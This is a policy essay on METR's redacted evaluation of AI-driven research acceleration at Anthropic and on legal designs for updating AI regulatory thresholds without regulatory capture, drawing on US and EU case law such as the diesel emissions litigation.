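Outside evaluators can look at evidence that a company won't publish and tell the public what they conclude. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is an ambitious attempt at this, but it showed how much readers of such reviews must take on trust. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR training data, interviews with researchers and scores for unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public.

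Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The public evidence came mainly from Anthropic's capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these fitted the data about equally well. An outsider with only this evidence couldn't tell whether progress had barely accelerated or nearly tripled in speed. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative.

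This matters because Anthropic uses its own threshold to judge how much AI is speeding up its research. In August the company publicly put the speed-up at less than double. In a private version of its report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below double but added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

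The public report alone would have given readers little idea how close the decision was, so the review added important information. METR could provide it because it had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Under these terms, a company can still decide which evidence to withhold, but it can't hide that it withheld some.

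In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued for going further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wrote that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Otherwise, she warned, nobody can tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one, and companies can hire the lenient one. She accepts that some secrets must be withheld, and that METR itself did not publish the instructions it gave to the AI models it used in another investigation.

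Anthropic justifies the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious argument from a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but the details may also be very valuable to Anthropic commercially. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about compute as an example of what the company considers commercially sensitive. Most current legal thresholds depend on that information, so a regulator that fully accepted the argument couldn't publish the evidence for its own decisions.

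On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's redacted report. In a reply on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to provide the full version but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December, pointing out that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee. In the United States, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends that Congress subpoena the report.

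If legislators or a regulator had confidential access to the evidence, they could check whether METR's conclusions follow from it, and competitors would learn nothing as long as those readers kept it secret. But a committee has few people who can interpret training data, and even METR's experts found much of the evidence ambiguous. A second evaluator with the same access would be a better check on METR's judgement. Anthropic says it is working with two other evaluators and talking to more, but so far it chooses them itself.

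## How can the law let a threshold change without giving a regulator free rein?

A legislature can limit what a regulator may decide when it writes the law that creates the updating power. Publication doesn't do this, because it only lets outsiders see how the regulator reached a decision. If the limits are too tight, the threshold goes out of date, but if they are too loose, the regulator can move it to suit a favoured company.

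### Four ways to divide the power

A legislature can keep the decision for itself, as California's does. A company that wants a different threshold must then win a public vote in the legislature. Stopping a bill is much easier than passing one, so this arrangement favors companies that like the existing threshold.

Another option is to let an agency decide unless lawmakers object, as in the EU. This is faster and lets the agency use current test results. But a veto can only stop a change, so it is no help when the agency does nothing.

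A legislature can also let an agency decide alone within fixed bounds, for example by allowing it to change a compute threshold by at most a factor of ten a year. A captured agency could still raise the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations to exempt one company's model, but it couldn't exempt the whole industry at once.

Bounds can also be too narrow, leaving an agency unable to replace an outdated measure. *Legal Considerations* describes US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An agency therefore needs the power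 to replace the measure as well as the number, but California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let its agency change only the number.

Finally, a formula in the law can move the threshold automatically. Nobody has to make a decision each time, so companies have no official to lobby. They can still lobby over the choice of formula, and they may control the data that go into it.

| Design | Time to make a change | Accuracy | Main opening for capture |
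|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature decides | Often a year or more | Lawmakers must predict where the technology will be when the law takes effect | Blocking a bill |
| Agency decides, subject to veto | In the EU, three to six months after adoption | Can reflect current tests | Lobbying the agency, or whoever holds the veto |
| Agency decides within bounds | In the US, several months to several years | Good, unless the technology changes in a way the bounds don't allow for | Lobbying for the convenient end of the permitted range |
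| Formula | None | Depends on the data and assumptions | Choosing the formula, or distorting the data |

*How four designs for an updating power compare.*

### Letting a formula move the line

One formula would lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. If the threshold starts at *T* operations and the law assumes that efficiency improves by a factor of *g* a year, the threshold after *t* years is *T*/*g*^*t*.

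Any error in *g* compounds. If the law assumes that efficiency improves sixfold a year and it improves only threefold, the threshold will be four times too low after two years and eight times too low after three. Published estimates of the rate differ by far more than a factor of two. A legislature could require a new estimate every year, but developers supply much of the data. A company that wanted a higher threshold could stop publishing compute figures for its most efficient models, which would make progress look slower.

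Even a correct rate would eventually make the threshold oddly low. After five years of sixfold annual gains, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have fallen to about 1.3 × 10^22, below the 10^23 that the European Commission uses to classify a model as general-purpose. A model trained with that much computation would by then match today's frontier models, so covering it might be right. But a great many developers could build one, and society may by then have learned to cope with what such models can do.

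A formula can instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared this approach with fixed thresholds. They projected that the computation used for AI worldwide will grow at a median rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They then divided the part used for training among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past.

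| Threshold | Models it covers | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | Total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | Total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| One tenth of the largest run so far | New models each year | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

*Kumar and Manning's forecasts for fixed and moving thresholds.*

By April 2025, about 30 public models had passed the 10^25 threshold and two had passed 10^26. A regulator with a fixed threshold would see its workload grow every year, while one with a moving threshold could plan for a steady number of models. The steady number partly depends on the assumption that compute will stay divided among large and small models as it has been. The forecasts also rely on estimates of training compute, and Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models is a reason to doubt that outsiders can estimate it well.

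*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities already implies a moving threshold, and that the Commission should therefore keep raising it as the frontier advances.

A moving threshold can exempt a model that hasn't changed. Suppose the law covers models trained with more than a tenth of the operations used in the largest run so far. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and the law no longer covers rivals' models below it, though they are as dangerous as before. The company could keep its rivals covered by keeping its new model secret, so the law would have to make developers report their largest runs, including those for models they use only internally.

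Covering only the top few models has similar problems. If the law covers the five highest-scoring models, a leading developer could release five versions of one model and push everyone else off the list. Counting developers instead of models would prevent that, but the developer in sixth place could still delay a release to avoid moving up. A list of five would also burden harmless developers if no model was dangerous, and miss three dangerous models if there were eight.

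These formulas match a regulator's workload to its staff, so they are suited to deciding which models to examine first, but not which models need safeguards.

### Writing the purpose into the law

When a legislature lets an agency use its judgement, it can specify the purpose of that judgement. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) make several proposals for doing this in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, but they wrote in their own names.

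The main tool proposed is a purpose clause, which states the law's intended scope and limits future updates to it. One sample clause would let a regulator extend coverage only to models that are the most advanced to date in some domain, or that materially and substantially increase the risk of a named harm. Another would direct the regulator to exclude models it confidently believes pose little or no material risk. Such clauses address some legislators' fear that an agency will use a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots.

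Arnold and Bernardo would also schedule regular reviews, each with a set procedure and timetable, so that companies know when a change might come. The law would name the data and criteria the regulator must consider, and give the job to a body with enough expertise and staff to act between reviews if necessary. They also suggest that individual models could be exempted from some requirements. For example, some of a developer's duties might be lifted if its model had been in use for months without materially adding to the risk.

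A clause for a US federal law might read:

> The Agency may change the threshold, or the test behind it, by regulation. It shall aim to cover every model that substantially increases the risk of an attack or accident killing more than 50 people, compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and to exclude every other model. It shall review the threshold every six months and publish its evidence. It shall consider test results, compliance costs and the number of developers affected, but not any developer's identity or nationality. Any change that would more than double the number of covered developers requires Congress's approval.

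Suppose the current threshold is 10^26 operations. A start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^25, and novices succeed at a simulated weapons task 40% of the time with the model and 5% without it. The model should be covered, and the clause lets the agency cover it. If lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would more than double the number of covered developers, the agency would need Congress's approval. It could avoid needing approval by adding a second threshold based on the weapons task, which would also burden fewer harmless companies than lowering the compute threshold.

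Suppose another company trains a translation model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model gives novices no measurable help. It is above the current threshold, but the clause requires the agency to exclude it. No compute threshold could cover the dangerous model and exclude this harmless one, because the dangerous model used a tenth as much compute. The agency would have to decide coverage by test score and use compute only to choose which models to test.

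The clause compares each model with "what people could do without advanced AI." If it instead compared each model with those already freely available, a single dangerous open-weight release would exempt every later model that was no more dangerous.

The word "substantially" in the clause still leaves room for favouritism. If a politically favoured company's model raised the success rate from 5% to 12%, the agency could call that increase insubstantial. But it would have to say so in public, and would find it hard to call the same increase substantial for a rival's model.

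### What American courts require

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the "nondelegation doctrine" Congress can't hand that power to an agency. But Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if the law includes an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices.

The Supreme Court applied this test to a regularly updated number in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, low-income people, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue, and each company pays that share of its own revenue. In the first quarter of 2022, the share was 25.2%. The challengers argued that the law was unconstitutional because Congress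 had set no maximum.

The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Congress had told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum. Congress had also specified who should benefit and what kinds of service qualified. The law described the service as an "evolving level" that the FCC would redefine as technology advanced, and the majority accepted this because the FCC still had to apply the law's other conditions.

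The majority also explained why a numerical cap can be a weaker limit than a verbal one. A law that let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion would barely restrain it. A law that let an agency choose any compute threshold between 10^20 and 10^30 operations would also leave it almost unlimited discretion. The sample clause above limits the agency much more, even though it mentions no compute figure. Congress must give more guidance for decisions that affect the whole economy than for narrow technical definitions, so telling an agency only to "define frontier models" would be risky.

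The ruling also bears on Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded body. The Court allowed a private company to prepare the FCC's projections because the FCC appoints the company's board, can revise its figures and makes the final decision. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. A private AI body could therefore recommend a threshold for an agency to approve, but Congress probably couldn't let it impose one on its members' competitors.

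*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. *Legal Considerations* gives an example of the change. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower isn't small. In 2011 the court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would decide for itself which definition fits the law better, and it would do the same if an agency and a developer disagreed about the meaning of "frontier model".

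Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by expressly giving the agency the power to define the term. The Court said in *Loper Bright* that judges should respect such a grant, while enforcing its limits and checking that the agency reasoned properly within them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, courts will continue to give deferential review to policy choices that Congress has left to an agency.

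*Legal Considerations* warns that if a law gives an agency power over compute thresholds alone, the agency might be unable to switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough. An agency with very broad power might switch and then lose in court, because judges want clear authorisation for decisions of great economic importance. The sample clause is meant to avoid both outcomes by naming the threshold and "the test behind it".

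Even an agency acting within its powers must not be "arbitrary or capricious". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sets out the Supreme Court's test. A rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to reflect a difference of opinion. Under the sample clause, an agency that raised the threshold to help an American company would be relying on a forbidden factor. A court would catch this only if the record revealed it, since an official could cite compliance costs instead.

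### The diesel case

In the EU, Parliament and the Council can let the Commission amend a law's "non-essential" elements, but must decide the essential ones themselves. The best test of how that rule applies to a numerical threshold came from car emissions.

A 2007 EU regulation set the limits for the "Euro 6" emission standard, including one of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Manufacturers proved compliance in a laboratory, but laboratory tests didn't reflect what cars emitted on the road, and Volkswagen had used software to cheat them. In January 2011, the Commission set up a working group with interested parties to develop a road test using portable instruments (Tatì, 2020, *Cities' Legal Actions in the EU*).

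In April 2016 the Commission set the emissions allowed in the new test by multiplying the legal limit by a "conformity factor" of 2.1 for a transitional period and 1.5 afterwards. A car could therefore emit 168 milligrams on the road, and later 120, and still pass, although the legal limit was 80.

The Commission called the factors "merely statistical and technical corrective elements" that allowed for uncertainty in road measurements. DW reported that they were also meant to give carmakers more time to adapt. These two reasons would justify different numbers. An allowance for measurement error should depend on how accurate the instruments are. On that basis, a factor of 2.1 makes sense only if they might read 168 for a car that actually emits 80. Giving carmakers more time is a decision to tolerate more pollution for a while.

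Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. In *Ville de Paris v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union ruled for the cities, holding that the limit was an essential element of the 2007 regulation and so the Commission had no power to change it. The court added that even if technical problems justified some adjustment, one this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard. It annulled the factors but kept the road tests. To avoid a legal gap, it left the factors in force for up to 12 months after the appeal deadline passed or an appeal failed.

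According to Climate Case Chart's *Germany v Ville de Paris and Others*, the Commission appealed in February 2019, and so did Germany and Hungary. In January 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union set the judgment aside because the cities had no right to sue (*Germany*, 2022).

A person or local authority can challenge a general EU rule only if it is of "direct concern" to them, meaning that it directly affects their legal position and leaves no discretion to those who carry it out. The cities argued that EU law stopped them from banning cars that had passed the test. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the relevant law governed the approval and sale of cars, not local traffic. The cities were still free to restrict polluting cars, so they couldn't challenge the rule that let carmakers sell them.

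The Court of Justice never decided whether the Commission had the power to set the factors. The General Court's reasoning no longer has legal force, but no higher court has rejected it, and it is persuasive. If a regulator can double a limit by calling the increase a correction, the number set by the legislature does little to constrain the regulator.

An AI regulator could do the same with a margin of error. For example, a hacking test might have a threshold of 60% and a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the rule covered a model only when the regulator was 95% confident that it was above 60%, the model would have to score about 66% to be covered. That margin favours developers, but it is based on the test's measured uncertainty. Requiring 75% would change the threshold, even if the regulator called the increase an allowance for uncertainty. The legislature could prevent this by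 capping the margin at, say, two standard errors.

The Commission has more freedom over the AI Act's compute threshold than it had over the emission limit, because the Act expressly allows it to change the number. But it couldn't use that power to rewrite the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

The ruling on who may sue is more worrying for AI. If the Commission lowered the compute threshold, a newly covered developer could argue that the change directly affected its legal position. If the Commission raised it too far, the exempted developers would have no reason to sue, and people worried about their models would probably have no right to. A rival that remained covered would also struggle to sue, because its duties wouldn't have changed. EU institutions and member states can sue without showing that the change directly affects them, but a government that wants to protect its own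 industry is unlikely to challenge a lenient rule. In the diesel case, Germany and Hungary took the Commission's side. The courts are therefore more likely to correct a threshold that is too strict than one that is too lenient.

### A revision, day by day

Suppose a US agency uses a hacking test with a threshold of 60%. In February 2027 it finds that models scoring 50% can use a new set of software tools to break into a realistic copy of a hospital's network. It wants to lower the threshold to 50%, and Congress has given it a fast procedure for doing so.

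| Day | Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The agency publishes its proposal and evidence, and issues a temporary threshold of 50% |
| 7 | 8 March | The temporary threshold takes effect |
| 30 | 31 March | Public comments close |
| 60 | 30 April | The agency answers the comments and publishes the final threshold |
| 90 | 30 May | Last day to appeal |
| 120 | 29 June | The final threshold takes effect and the temporary one expires |
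| 180 | 28 August | Deadline for the court's decision |

*A hypothetical fast procedure for changing a capability threshold.*

One developer already sells a model that scores 54%. From 8 March it must report incidents and restrict access to the model's hacking abilities, but it has until 29 June to meet the more expensive duties, such as an outside audit. The developer appeals on 20 May because it thinks the agency's copy of the hospital network was unrealistically weak. The final threshold applies during the appeal unless the developer persuades the court that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer serious, lasting harm. If the threshold stays in force and the developer wins in August, it will have paid for an audit it didn't need.

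The temporary threshold lapses on day 120 even if the agency hasn't finished the final one, and the agency can't renew it on the same evidence. It needs an expiry date because an emergency power without one can easily become the ordinary way to make rules. US law already has an emergency route that lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause". Mark and Scher cite a 2012 survey by a government watchdog in which agencies had issued a third of their rules without prior notice. They also describe how the government used the exception in 2003 to issue rules on revoking pilots' licences, citing the attacks of September 2001, and how a court upheld those rules.

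The ordinary US procedure would take much longer. A White House office can spend up to 90 days reviewing a significant proposal and another 90 reviewing the final rule. Adding 60 days for comments, 60 to answer them, and 60 before the rule takes effect brings the total to 360 days, so the new threshold would take effect on 24 February 2028. The agency might also need permission to collect information from developers. Mark and Scher say that process takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 with the last review included. They recommend that Congress exempt AI rules from these requirements, and the 120-day calendar assumes that Congress has done so.

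Kumar and Manning forecast that developers will release about 15 near-frontier models a year, or one every 24 days. At that rate, about 15 would appear during the ordinary procedure and five during the fast one, but probably none in the week before the temporary threshold takes effect. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by almost half even during the fast procedure.

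### The case against safeguards

Every safeguard against capture also gives companies a way to stall. A company that likes the existing threshold can ask for more time to comment, submit thousands of pages and then sue. Mark and Scher note that complex rules may need a comment period of 180 days, which would move the effective date in the example from day 120 to day 270. About 11 models near the frontier would appear before that date, instead of five. Critics of safeguards can reasonably argue that a slightly biased regulator that acts in a week would serve the public better than an impartial one that takes a year.

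But regulators can also be slow when the law requires few steps of them. The European Commission has to consult only the member states' experts before it proposes a new compute threshold, and in more than two years it hasn't adopted one. A legal deadline would have sped it up more than removing that consultation. Fixed deadlines for comments and appeals also limit how long a company can stall, and the company gains less from stalling if a temporary threshold already applies.

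The law could go further and make the proposed threshold final if the agency misses its deadline. Companies that want to keep the old threshold would then gain nothing by slowing the agency down. A captured agency could exploit this rule by proposing a lenient threshold and waiting, so the rule should apply only when the agency proposes to cover more models. It would still suit a large company that wants to burden its smaller rivals, but those rivals would have the right and the motive to appeal, whereas hardly anyone may be able to challenge an exemption.

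None of this helps if a developer publishes a dangerous open-weight model before even the temporary threshold takes effect. Only a duty that already applies before release, such as testing every model above a fairly low compute threshold, would give the agency a chance to act in time.
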